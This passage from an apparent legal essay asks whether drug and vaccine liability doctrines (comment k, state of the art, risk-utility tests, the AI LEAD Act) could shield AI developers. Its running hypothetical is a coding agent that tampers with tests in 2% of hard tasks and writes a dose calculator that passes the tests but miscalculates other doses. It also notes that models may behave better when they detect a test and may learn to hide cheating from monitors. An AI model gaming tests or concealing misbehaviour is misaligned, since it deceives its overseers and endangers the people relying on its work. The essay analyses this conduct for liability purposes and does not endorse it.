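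In *Toner v. Lederle Laboratories* (1987), the Idaho Supreme Court adopted comment k but refused to apply it to all drugs, because the comment refers only to "some" products. The seller must prove, for each product, that the design was as safe as the best available testing and research permitted, that no feasible alternative would have served the same purpose at lower overall risk, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the dangers.

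Courts are to judge all this using the best information available at the time of sale, not just what the seller knew, so a seller gains nothing by staying uninformed. Later sales lose the protection if new information makes the risk look worse or someone finds a safer design. An AI developer would therefore have to requalify for the protection as alignment research advances, even if it kept selling the same model.

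The court held that comment k gives no protection against negligence claims. This mattered because the family's main complaint was that Lederle had failed to develop a safer vaccine. Eli Lilly had sold an alternative, made by treating the killed bacteria with salt, and early studies linked it to fewer local reactions such as swelling. Lederle compared Lilly's vaccine with its own and experimented with a similar product until 1975. According to the federal court, nobody had shown that Lilly's vaccine caused fewer severe reactions, though the family disputed this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also refused to relicense Lilly's vaccine, so selling it would have been a crime.

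That is a stronger claim of impossibility than the coding agent's developer can make, since no law forbids read-only test files. Yet the jury found Lederle negligent. The Idaho judges' opinion establishes that qualifying under comment k would not have ended the case. It leaves open whether Lederle could have done better, because the judges did not have the trial record and presumed that the evidence supported the verdict.

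Sellers sometimes win under the case-by-case approach. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court also rejected automatic protection, but the majority found that a pertussis vaccine of the same general type was unavoidably unsafe. One justice agreed with the rule but dissented from that finding.

Accounts differ on which approach is more common. The California court believed that almost every state to consider the question had protected all prescription drugs. Lindenfeld and Tran, in *Prescription Drugs and Design Defect Liability*, call blanket protection the minority position, although they favor it as the most consistent and fair. The accounts may differ partly because they count differently. The California judges acknowledged that most of the courts that agreed with them had applied comment k without analyzing its language in detail.

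### The test of "any class of patients"

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) has a separate rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if its risks are so great relative to its benefits that reasonable health-care providers who knew of both would not prescribe it for any class of patients.

Suppose a drug damages the liver in most people but is the best treatment for one rare disease. It passes the test, because doctors would prescribe it to patients with that disease. A patient who took it for a headache and suffered liver damage would have no design claim, and would have to show that the warnings were inadequate or sue the doctor.

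Supporters of section 6(c) argue that it does not give manufacturers immunity, because a claimant can still win by showing that doctors would have chosen a safer drug already on the market for every class of patients. Not all courts have been convinced. Shifton (2002), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, quotes one that refused to adopt the rule because it "has no basis in the case law". Henderson and Twerski (2015), in *Drug Design Liability*, argue instead that courts should stop using comment k.

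Section 6(c) would favor developers if it were applied to AI. If "class of patients" became "class of customers", the coding agent would easily pass the test, because a reasonable person would let it build a photo gallery. The clinic's patient would then have no design claim, even if nobody should have used the agent for medical software. A doctor is supposed to keep a drug away from patients it doesn't suit, but nobody does this for a coding agent unless the developer does, for example by blocking medical projects.

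### What vaccine makers gave in return

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven two of the three American manufacturers of DTP vaccine out of the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which protects manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects if they prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

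In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what "unavoidable" means. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in 1992, had more than 100 over the next month, and was left with a lasting disability. Her parents argued that Congress had borrowed the word from comment k, and that a manufacturer therefore had to show in each case that it could not have made the vaccine safer.

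The Court disagreed by six votes to two and held that the Act bars all design-defect claims over vaccine side effects. The majority reasoned that any side effect could be avoided by using a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so "unavoidable" must mean unavoidable with the design actually used.

An AI developer would welcome the same reading, because it would count tampering as unavoidable in any model that tampers. But the majority based that reading on the wording and structure of the Act, and expressly declined to rely on comment k, which it described as "a hodge-podge of criteria and a few examples".

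The dissenters would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design could eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and utility. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would count as a compromise. A court assessing a coding agent would face the same difficulty if the safer version were slower or needed more supervision.

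This protection for vaccine makers comes with federal regulation. The FDA must license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. The license specifies how to make the vaccine and which directions and warnings must accompany it, and the FDA can revoke the license. More than 90 regulations govern the manufacturing process. Manufacturers and health-care providers must report adverse side effects, and federal programs monitor safety and promote the development of safer vaccines.

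The Act also created a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. A family files a claim in a federal court, where an official normally has to decide it within 240 days. The family does not have to prove that the vaccine was defective, and if a listed injury appeared within the listed time after vaccination, they do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. The fund pays for care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death. The Bruesewitzes' claim failed, and they received only $126,800 for legal fees and costs.

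A developer seeking equivalent protection would need an approval process, a source of compensation that does not depend on proving fault, and probably a statute. In *Toner*, the drug industry asked for immunity from both strict liability and negligence for any drug that satisfied the FDA and comment k. The Idaho judges replied that a court was not equipped to make that public health policy choice.

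### The four conditions and the dose calculator

If a court did apply comment k to the coding agent, the developer would have the most trouble with the first condition, that no one can make the product safe. Whether the agent meets it depends on what counts as the product. If the product is the trained model alone, the developer has a good argument, because no training method brought tampering to zero. But the clinic's programmer used an agent with permission to edit files, and the developer could have shipped that agent with test files locked by default.

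Programmers often want an agent to write tests or correct faulty ones, which it cannot do if the test files are locked. The developer could reduce this problem by having the agent ask before it edits a test. Under the Idaho approach, an imperfect alternative still counts if it serves the product's purpose at lower overall risk. The developer would have to prove that no such alternative was feasible, and on the facts of the example it would probably fail.

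Comment k would fit much better than it does in the original case if the developer had already locked the files and recommended checking the program against cases the agent had never seen. The agent might still have written a calculator that recognized the test cases, returned the right doses for those, and miscalculated the rest. If that fault went undetected despite the developer's precautions, the injury would have come from a residual risk.

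The vaccine in *Toner* offers a rough comparison for the second condition. It was expected to cause a severe reaction once in every 100,000 to 310,000 doses. The agent tampers in one of every 50 hard tasks, but most tampering injures nobody. If one tampered run in 2,000 led to a severe injury, the agent would injure someone about once in 100,000 hard tasks, matching the vaccine's higher rate. Nobody in the example has measured how often tampering leads to injury, so the developer could not show that the agent was even this safe. One customer may also set an agent thousands of tasks, while a child receives only a handful of DTP doses.

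The benefits are harder to compare. Before the vaccine, pertussis was among the leading causes of death in children in the early twentieth century. Without the agent, the clinic's programmer would have written the calculator by hand, more slowly and perhaps with different mistakes. The developer would want to count the agent's benefits to all its customers, while the patient would count only the benefits of using it for medical software. Comment k refers to a product's "intended and ordinary use", which helps the patient if the developer advertised the agent for every kind of software. If the developer had told clinics not to use it, medical work would not be an intended use, and the dispute would be over whether the clinic had misused the product.

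The third condition, proper preparation, is easy to meet if every customer receives an identical copy of the model. But under Geistfeld's reading of the Restatement, failing to achieve a stated safe outcome counts as a manufacturing defect. Comment k does not cover manufacturing defects, so a court that accepted this reading would not consider the rest of the rule.

The fourth condition requires the developer to have disclosed the problem. An on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes would be a weak warning, because the programmer would not learn from it that the agent may alter the tests meant to catch its mistakes. A useful warning would include the 2% figure and the kind of task it came from. Proper directions would be to lock the test files and have someone else check the doses. If the developer published none of this, it would lose the protection of comment k in both California and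 Idaho, even if the tendency could not be fixed.

### How far an AI model resembles a drug

**Social value.** In *Brown*, the court distinguished drugs from products that "make work easier". A coding agent plainly belongs in the second group. An AI system that helped to diagnose a fatal disease would have a better claim to be treated like a drug, but that claim would not extend to other products built on the same model. The court's concern about prices does apply to AI, since lawsuits would make models more expensive. But higher prices can't be enough on their own, because then every useful product would qualify for the rule.

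**Prior approval.** The California judges noted that prescription drug users have more protection than other consumers, because the FDA controls testing, manufacturing, marketing and warning labels. No agency had reviewed the coding agent in the example. The calculator itself might have needed review, because the FDA classifies some medical software as a device (Tschider, 2024, *Humans Outside the Loop*). But a regulator who approved the calculator would not have assessed how often the agent tampers with tests.

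A drug manufacturer normally satisfies its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Hall describes this "learned intermediary" rule as overwhelmingly adopted, though scholars dispute it. The developer could argue that the programmer was also an expert and could have read the altered tests. But a doctor knows the drug's risks and examines the patient who will bear them. In the clinic, the programmer knows something about the agent but has never met the patient. The medical staff who know the patient may not know that an agent wrote the calculator.

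Section 6(d) of the Restatement (Third) addresses a similar gap by requiring a manufacturer to warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that doctors and nurses cannot act on the warning themselves. The developer of a coding agent has no practical way to give such a direct warning. Tschider also cautions that companies can shift liability onto a "human in the loop", a person whose job is to supervise an AI system, even when that person cannot understand how the system fails.

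People who take a prescription drug usually accept its risk to treat their own illness. The clinic's patient did not choose the agent and may not have known it existed. Tschider explains that a defendant who argues that someone accepted a risk typically has to show that the person knew of the danger, understood its extent and faced it voluntarily. The programmer might meet those requirements if the developer's warning was specific, but the patient meets none of them.

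**Injured third parties.** The developer's best answer on consent comes from *Brown*. The plaintiffs had not yet been born when their mothers took DES, and the court still applied comment k, so injury to someone who never chose the product is not enough to defeat the defense. But the warning in *Brown* would have gone to a doctor who was treating the mother because of that pregnancy, and a good warning could have protected the child as well. No such relationship connects the programmer to the patient.

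Vaccines give another reason to treat third parties with care. A vaccine prevents outbreaks only if most people receive it, so each vaccinated child takes a small risk partly for the benefit of others. The clinic's patient likewise bore a risk that made software cheaper for other people. The comparison supports compensating the patient, as Congress arranged for people injured by vaccines, at least as much as it supports protecting the developer.

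### Whether to extend the rule to AI

Existing proposals that compare AI to drugs are mostly about regulation. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) uses the system for FDA-approved medical products as a model because it combines federal regulation with product liability suits. In Lawfare, Sharkey describes this combination as strict safety review before a product is sold and litigation afterward. A developer that invoked comment k alone would be asking for less litigation without undergoing the safety review.

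The best case for extending the rule rests on its wording, because Comment k applies to "products" and calls unavoidable danger "especially common" in drugs, which implies that other products can have it too. Under Idaho's version, the developer would have to prove that it had used the safest feasible design and that the benefits clearly outweighed the risk. It would also have to disclose what it knew, and it would remain liable for negligence. In exchange, it would not be strictly liable for a danger that nobody could remove. The rule would also partly address Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because developers would have to publish the 2% figure to be protected.

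Horvath's *Medical Device Dangers* gives the strongest reason for caution. Comment k does not mention medical devices, but Horvath's study of court decisions finds that over the past 25 years courts have increasingly used it to limit device makers' liability. Horvath argues that this has weakened one of the manufacturers' main incentives to find out how dangerous their products are. Such research is expensive, and the results may hurt sales. By one estimate, the main clinical study for a new high-risk device takes nearly five years and costs $31 million.

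The effect is worst for products that regulators scrutinize least. Federal law blocks most product liability suits over new high-risk devices, but the FDA generally requires extensive evidence before approving them. Suits can proceed over the larger group of intermediate-risk devices, for which the FDA requires much less evidence. When courts apply comment k to that group, they reduce the pressure to produce safety information, and the FDA adds little pressure of its own. A coding agent that needs no regulatory approval would be a more extreme case.

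Horvath and Ramakrishnan seem to disagree about whether liability encourages developers to gather information about risks or to suppress it. Both effects are plausible. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers it can fix, but less reason to document those it can't, since the record will help the next person who sues. Ramakrishnan's concern is therefore stronger for known risks that can't be fixed. But comment k can address it only if courts strictly enforce the duty to disclose, and a blanket rule like California's gives a company little reason to investigate beyond what it must warn about.

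A simpler argument, from John Villasenor's *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* (Brookings Institution, 2019), is that companies that want the benefits of learning algorithms should also accept their risks. Villasenor was writing about systems that change after sale in ways the manufacturer cannot foresee. The argument is at least as strong against a developer that measured the danger before release and knew the figure when it set its price.

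Idaho's version would do less damage than California's, but it might not help developers much. The Idaho judges observed that deciding whether a product qualifies under comment k "varies little" from deciding whether the seller acted reasonably in designing and marketing it. Most courts already use some form of the risk-utility test for designs. Where the claimant must also show a reasonable alternative design, the developer could win without comment k, because Tschider notes that some AI systems may have no such alternative. The comment would matter more in a state that still judges designs by what ordinary consumers expect.

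California's version would end strict liability for the design of every AI model, including models with little value and models whose defects have obvious fixes. The judges in *Brown* accepted that result for drugs partly because regulators and doctors stood between the manufacturer and the patient. California's version would still leave open whether a company can be negligent for putting a dangerous product on the market at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused in 1996 to extend strict liability to manufacturers of prescription drugs, and later had to decide the negligence question in a case about a diet drug.

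## Asbestos and a swimming pool: the state of the art in American courts

Courts apply comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The maker of any other product has to argue impossibility under ordinary defect law, and the result depends on what the maker says was impossible. American courts use "the state of the art" for both claims about knowledge and claims about engineering. An asbestos company makes a claim about knowledge when it argues that no doctor of the time could have connected its insulation with lung disease. A pool company makes a claim about engineering when it argues that nobody had a less slippery liner to offer.

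The coding agent's developer can rely only on the claim about engineering. The court decisions about knowledge still affect the developer, because they settle what a maker owes people once it knows of a danger.

### What the asbestos makers could have known

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him in 1969. At the end of a working day he blew asbestos dust out of his nose by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before his case reached trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a verdict holding six manufacturers strictly liable for selling insulation without a warning.

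The manufacturers had to warn only of dangers they could reasonably have foreseen, and they lost because there was ample evidence of the danger of asbestos. An English case of asbestosis in a textile worker dates from 1924, American doctors reported cases among insulation workers as early as 1934, and the hazard was common medical knowledge by the mid-1930s. A 1945 survey found only three cases among shipyard workers and called the covering of pipes on naval vessels relatively safe, but 95% of those workers had spent less than ten years in the trade, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A 1965 study of 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union found asbestosis in almost half of them.

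The Fifth Circuit held each manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert, who must follow the research and test the product. According to the trial evidence, none of the manufacturers had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it. The 1945 survey also suggests that a court might not accept a developer's reassuring test results as an excuse for missing a danger if the test could not have detected it. A low cheating rate may be that kind of result if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

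Borel's side argued that asbestos insulation was an unavoidably unsafe product, and the judges were willing to assume that its usefulness might justify selling it. They still required a warning, because an insulation worker has as much right as anyone else to decide whether to take a risk. They relied on an earlier decision that required a polio vaccine's manufacturer to disclose a roughly one-in-a-million risk of catching the disease from the vaccine, because the possible injury was so serious.

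### Liability for the unknowable, and the retreat from it

The New Jersey Supreme Court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), which combined six cases brought by workers and their survivors. The asbestos companies said doctors believed until the 1960s that only textile workers, who breathed much thicker dust, were in danger. The workers disputed this but also argued that it made no difference. The court assumed the companies' account was true and still unanimously struck out the state-of-the-art defense.

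The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the condition of the product, and a product that was unsafe because of the state of science was still unsafe. The judges preferred to spread the cost of injuries through prices rather than leave it with the victims. They also doubted that a jury could decide what a scientist might have discovered in a given year with the tests then available.

Another of their arguments applies well to AI. Knowledge of a danger depends partly on how much the industry has spent looking for it, so a company that spends little on safety research should not benefit from the resulting ignorance. Knowledge of how to fix a danger also depends partly on spending, and reward hacking might have been solved by now if developers had spent more on graders and less on larger models. But a claimant who argued this would have to prove what the extra research would have found,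 which is the sort of question the New Jersey Supreme Court thought juries could not answer. The argument works better as a reason for strict liability than as an accusation against a particular developer.

According to a history published by the New Jersey Courts, people thought *Beshada* went too far. The court retreated two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned gray because her father, a doctor, gave her a tetracycline antibiotic when she was small. He said it was Declomycin, made by Lederle, the company in the Idaho vaccine case. Lederle argued that nobody knew of the side effect when the company distributed its literature on the drug, and a jury found in Lederle's favor.

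The judges ordered a new trial. They limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and measured a maker's duty to warn by the information reasonably available when it sold the product. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," they wrote. But they put the burden of proof on the maker, which usually knows the field best and has often done the testing.

This did little to help Lederle, because in November 1962 it had written to the FDA proposing a warning that any tetracycline could discolor children's teeth. The FDA replied in 1963 that there was practically no specific clinical evidence about Declomycin. Lederle kept selling Declomycin without the warning until December 1963, while Feldman was still taking it. The judges held that, for that last year, a verdict based on Lederle's ignorance would be a miscarriage of justice.

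Lederle's position resembles that of an AI developer that has found test tampering in its earlier models and releases a new one before measuring tampering in it. In *Feldman*, knowledge about the drug family was enough to require a warning. The New Jersey Supreme Court added that complaints from users can also give a maker the necessary knowledge, and that a maker that learns of a danger after the sale may have to tell existing customers. That would be easier for an AI developer than it was for a drug company in 1963, because an AI developer usually has its customers' addresses.

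California reached a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Carl Anderson, an electrician, said he had contracted asbestosis at a naval shipyard where he worked from 1941 to 1976. The California Supreme Court decided that companies sued for failing to warn may present evidence that a risk was "neither known nor knowable" when they made or distributed the product.

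The rule is stricter than negligence. A company whose own tests contradict the prevailing scientific view might reasonably decide not to warn, and a negligence claim could then fail. The company would still lose under strict liability, because the standard is the best scientific knowledge generally available. An AI developer therefore could not rely on its own clean test results if outside testers had already established that similar models tamper with tests.

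Two justices wrote separately. Justice Broussard noted that evidence about scientific knowledge may be irrelevant when a claimant relies only on what ordinary consumers expect of a product, since a product can fall short of those expectations whatever its maker could have known. Justice Mosk thought the California Supreme Court was once again bringing negligence into strict liability, and that the distinction the majority drew often made little practical difference.

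None of these decisions helps the developer in the clinic case. Under *Beshada* its knowledge is irrelevant, and under the other three its knowledge creates the duty to warn. *Feldman* and *Anderson* preserved a defense for makers facing an undiscovered risk, but this developer knew of the risk because the 2% figure is in its own files.

### A swimming pool with no safer liner

In May 1974 Gary O'Brien, who was 23, arrived uninvited at a house in New Jersey and dived into an above-ground pool containing about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom, and his head struck it. A sticker on the outside of the pool said "DO NOT DIVE" in letters about half an inch high.

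At trial, O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The expert for Muskin, the manufacturer, argued that slipperiness was a safety feature, because a diver's outstretched arms would glide forward and keep the head off the bottom. The judge let the jury consider only whether the warning was adequate. The jury attributed 15% of the fault to Muskin and 85% to O'Brien, who therefore received nothing.

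In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp.* (1983), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial in which the jury could consider the pool's design. O'Brien did not have to prove that a safer liner existed. A jury might decide that the pool's danger outweighed its usefulness even if there was no other way to make the bottom of an above-ground pool.

The court applied the risk-utility test, for which it listed seven factors:

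- how useful the product is to the user and the public
- how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive
- whether users can avoid the danger by taking care
- whether users are likely to know of the danger
- whether the maker can spread the loss through its prices or insurance

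The state of the art, in the sense of what anyone could build, bears mainly on the third and fourth factors. A developer that proves nobody can cure reward hacking has not addressed the other five. The clinic's patient did not know of the danger and could not have avoided the overdose by taking care, while the developer could have bought insurance. The developer's strongest factor is the agent's usefulness. The New Jersey Supreme Court said that judges and juries should treat a luxury differently from a product that meets a critical need and can be designed in only one way. A recreational pool is closer to a luxury, and a coding agent is probably in between.

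The majority also accepted that liability might persuade a manufacturer to stop selling a product it had already made as safe as possible. Justice Schreiber, who dissented on this point, called the result absolute liability. Schreiber argued that a pool with an adequate warning was not defective unless a feasible alternative design existed. In an extreme case, such as a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets at children, Schreiber would have let a judge impose liability on a whole class of products. Schreiber would not have left that decision to a jury, because a jury hears about one accident and its verdict does not bind the next jury. The majority replied that this approach would let manufacturers avoid liability with a warning label, however many people their products killed.

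That reply has some force against a developer that publishes its 2% figure and does nothing else. Schreiber's worry about juries is also reasonable. One jury could find a coding agent defective in March and another could clear the same agent in June, and the developer would not know whether it could keep selling the agent.

### The requirement of a safer alternative

New Jersey's legislature soon largely sided with Schreiber. Under a 1987 statute, which the state's highest court quotes in *Cavanaugh v. Skil Corp.*, a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design if no "practical and technically feasible alternative design" existed when the product left its control. The legislature made a narrow exception for extremely dangerous products of little or no use. New Jersey Courts' instructions to judges, in *Charge 5.40D-3*, now treat a reasonable safer design as part of the risk-utility test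 and reserve the additional factors for unusual cases.

The American Law Institute took a similar position in section 2(b) of its Restatement (Third), which requires the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes this as a move from strict liability toward something more like negligence. The Institute's commentary lists above-ground swimming pools among the common products that a court should not condemn as a category without such proof.

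The commentary allows an exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, one with so little value and so much danger that no sensible person would sell or buy it. Its example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If a claimant had to find a safer gun that still fired hard pellets, there might not be one, because the toy's defining feature is what makes it dangerous. A useful coding agent would fall well outside this exception, even with a 2% tampering rate. A claimant in a state that follows section 2(b) therefore needs an alternative design, and the developer's case depends on persuading the court that there was none.

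### Why industry practice does not settle the matter

The developer would probably first point out that its rivals' agents also tamper with tests and that few come with better protection. This is evidence of custom, or what companies usually do, which courts distinguish from what companies could do. In *O'Brien*, the judges noted that custom may lag behind technology, so a manufacturer may have to adopt a safer design that its industry does not use.

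The best-known authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A government station had broadcast an evening forecast of worsening winds, but the two tugs had no proper radio receivers. One of their masters testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a forecast like it. Four other tows had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of an earlier forecast.

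Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left it to the crews. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless found the tugs unseaworthy, because an adequate radio cost little, worked fairly reliably and gave great protection. In the passage Whitney reprints in *Economics 319*, Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He also found no real custom in this case, since some tugs had radios and some did not.

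The same could be said of runtime monitors for coding agents. Some developers, including Anthropic, already use programs that block dangerous actions in their own work, so a rival could not claim that nobody had thought of them. The tug owners also could not avoid liability by blaming the barges, which leaked and had pumps that failed. The Second Circuit held both the tugs and the barges at fault, and the tug owners paid half the damages for each lost barge. A developer that blamed the clinic's programmer for not checking the doses might likewise reduce its share of the damages but not eliminate it.

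Hyperdimensional suggests several compromises that would change this. Under one, companies or a standards body would set best practices for AI safety, and a company that met them would have an effective safe harbor from liability. Developers would have more certainty than they do now. But unless someone outside the industry had a say in the standards, the industry would be setting the test for its own conduct, which Hand refused to allow.

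### What counts as a safer design for a model

As under comment k, much depends on whether "design" means only the trained model or the whole agent, including its permissions and surrounding software. Nobody can build a model without the tendency, but the same model could run with the test files locked, or under a monitor that stops any run in which the tests change.

The wider meaning seems right. People who want a dose calculator written buy a service rather than a set of model weights, and the developer decides which files the model can edit and who or what checks its work. In *O'Brien*, one of Muskin's own managers admitted that deeper embossing was possible. It would probably have made the vinyl less slippery, and it required no new material.

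A footnote in *Beshada* gives a better comparison. The court separated the question of whether a product does more good than harm from the question of whether its maker has reduced the risk as far as the product's usefulness allows. A car without seatbelts easily passes the first test because cars are so useful, but it fails the second because seatbelts would make it safer without making it less useful. Like a seatbelt, which does not stop drivers from crashing, a monitor can make a model safer without curing its tendency to cheat. The court left open whether makers could plead the state of the art in cases about safety devices, so the footnote supports the comparison but does not settle it.

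The developer has two reasonable objections. The first is that some restrictions turn the agent into a different product. An agent without file access could not tamper with anything, but it could not do the job either, so a court should not count it as an alternative. Locked test files are a harder case, but an agent that can ask permission to edit a test is still mostly as useful.

The other objection is that a precaution may prevent one accident and cause others. Under New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-1*, an alternative is not reasonable if it leaves the product no safer overall, even if it would have prevented the injury in the case. A monitor that interrupts programmers every few minutes might teach them to approve everything without reading it. The risk also depends on whether the developer uses the monitor only to stop bad runs or also trains the model against it, which METR warns can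 teach a model to hide its cheating.

### What a monitor would be worth

An example with invented figures shows how to work out when leaving out a monitor is careless. Suppose customers set the agent 1 million hard tasks a year and it tampers with 2% of them, or 20,000. If one tampered task in 10,000 leads to an injury, and each injury costs $1 million, the expected harm is two injuries a year, or $2 million. A monitor that stops 80% of the harm would prevent $1.6 million of it a year, which is more than the $500,000 a year the monitor costs.

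| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 2 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of the monitor | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total cost | $2,000,000 | $900,000 |

The monitor saves $1.6 million of harm for $500,000. Hand later put this kind of comparison into algebra, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability of the injury P times the loss L. Since the monitor only reduces the probability, from P₀ to P₁, the comparison here is

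B < (P₀ − P₁) × L, or $500,000 < (2 − 0.4) × $1,000,000,

with P₀ and P₁ standing for the expected number of injuries in a year. The developer that left out the monitor was careless, although no cure for the tendency exists.

The result depends heavily on the injury rate, which nobody in the example has measured. If only one tampered task in 32,000 hurt someone, the expected harm would be $625,000 and the monitor would save $500,000, exactly what it cost. Below that rate, leaving it out would be reasonable on these figures. False alarms would add to the monitor's cost. If it wrongly stopped 1% of the 980,000 honest tasks, programmers would have to deal with 9,800 false alarms. At the injury rate originally assumed, the monitor would still be worth having if each alarm took $20 of working time, or $196,000 in total, but not if each took more than about $112.

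The patient also has to prove that the monitor would probably have prevented this overdose. That is fairly easy if the monitor stops 80% of the harm. If it stopped only 40%, it would still prevent $800,000 of harm at a cost of $500,000, so leaving it out would still be careless. But any particular patient would probably have been injured anyway, so everyone injured could lose for lack of proof. Good records would help, because experts could run the monitor on the record of the job and see whether it caught the altered tests.

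With the monitor in place, $400,000 of expected harm remains. A second monitor at the same price would not be worth buying, since it could prevent at most $400,000 of harm. Locking the test files might be worthwhile if it cost $50,000 in lost convenience and prevented half of the remaining harm, leaving $200,000. Only the harm that remains after the developer has taken every worthwhile measure is a residual risk. At that point, the developer can validly plead impossibility in response to the charge that it omitted a precaution. The diet drug case addresses the separate question of whether the developer should have released the agent for medical work at all.

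### Rivals' models as evidence

A claimant can also try to prove that a better model was feasible by pointing to one that a competitor already sells. Test tampering is not yet easy to compare across models, because testers use such different tasks. The tendency to guess is easier to compare, and it can also hurt people, such as when a model that does not know the safe dose makes one up.

A tester can give every model the same questions and measure, among those each model fails to answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer rather than "I don't know." If a rival's rate were far lower, the developer could hardly testify that every leading model guesses about as often as its own. But a model that refused to answer anything would score zero, so a reasonable alternative must also be comparably useful.

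Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 400, giving 240 false answers. A second model answers only 300 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5% of the other 700, giving 35 false answers. The second model gives 205 fewer false answers but 300 fewer correct ones. It is probably the better product for a clinic looking up doses, but it may well be worse for someone collecting ideas they will check anyway. A claimant might therefore do better to compare the developer's model with a rival that answers as many questions correctly but guesses somewhat more than the second model.

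The developer could still argue that it does not know how its rival built the safer model. This is a fair point if the method is secret, since the New Jersey Supreme Court defined the state of the art by the expertise and scientific knowledge existing in an industry when a company designs its product. One company's success does not prove that every company could have done the same. The argument is weaker if the developer's own earlier model guessed less, or if the developer could have reduced guessing by training the model to decline more often but chose not to because customers prefer answers. A rival's result is also little evidence of what was feasible for a model sold a year earlier.

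### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025), would make the requirement of a safer alternative federal law for AI. It would let injured people and the federal and state attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court. A claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This is nearly the wording of section 2(b). The bill also copies the exception, so a claimant would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

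The bill's definitions support the wider meaning of design. The summary in the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* defines the product as an AI system, which can include software and tools. Its design covers the system's intended characteristics, the choice of training data, and processes such as training and auditing. A claimant could argue that a monitor or a set of permissions is an intended characteristic of the system, but the definition mentions neither, so the developer could argue the opposite.

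The bill is unclear about when a claimant must show an alternative design. It lists careless design and "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" as separate grounds for suing, and developers would be strictly liable on the second even if they had taken all possible care. The alternative-design requirement refers expressly to the first ground but borrows the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the second. A claimant with no alternative to offer would sue on the second ground and argue that the requirement did not apply. A developer would reply that this reading makes the requirement pointless. Courts would have to decide, and their answer could settle a case about a known risk that has no fix.

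Under the bill, as in *Feldman* and *Anderson*, the duty to warn depends on whether the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Unlike *Feldman*, the bill requires the claimant to prove this. That requirement would do little to protect a developer that had measured a tampering rate, provided the claimant's lawyers could obtain the figure.

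The U.S. Senate bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

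## Infected blood: the European defense and risks known but not detectable

In 1985 the European Economic Community, now the EU, wrote the development-risks defense into legislation. The defense covers undiscovered risks but, unlike comment k, does not cover known dangers that nobody can remove. Courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a maker knows that some of its products are dangerous but cannot tell which ones. A developer whose model tampers with 2% of hard tasks would like to be treated as such a maker.

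### How thalidomide led to the defense

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies had malformations as a result. Izquierdo Grau traces the development-risks defense back to this scandal in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. The victims had a strong case for a law that did not require proof of carelessness, while drug companies wanted protection from liability for dangers that scientists had not yet discovered.

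Article 1 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (1976) would have made a maker liable for a defect "whether or not he knew or could have known" of it. The Commission reasoned that a maker can spread the cost of injuries over everyone who buys the product, whereas an exemption for unknowable defects would leave the injured person to bear the risk alone. It also expected injuries from such defects to be extremely rare. In return, liability would end after about ten years and be capped at 25 million units of account, a forerunner of the euro, for all personal injuries from the same defect.

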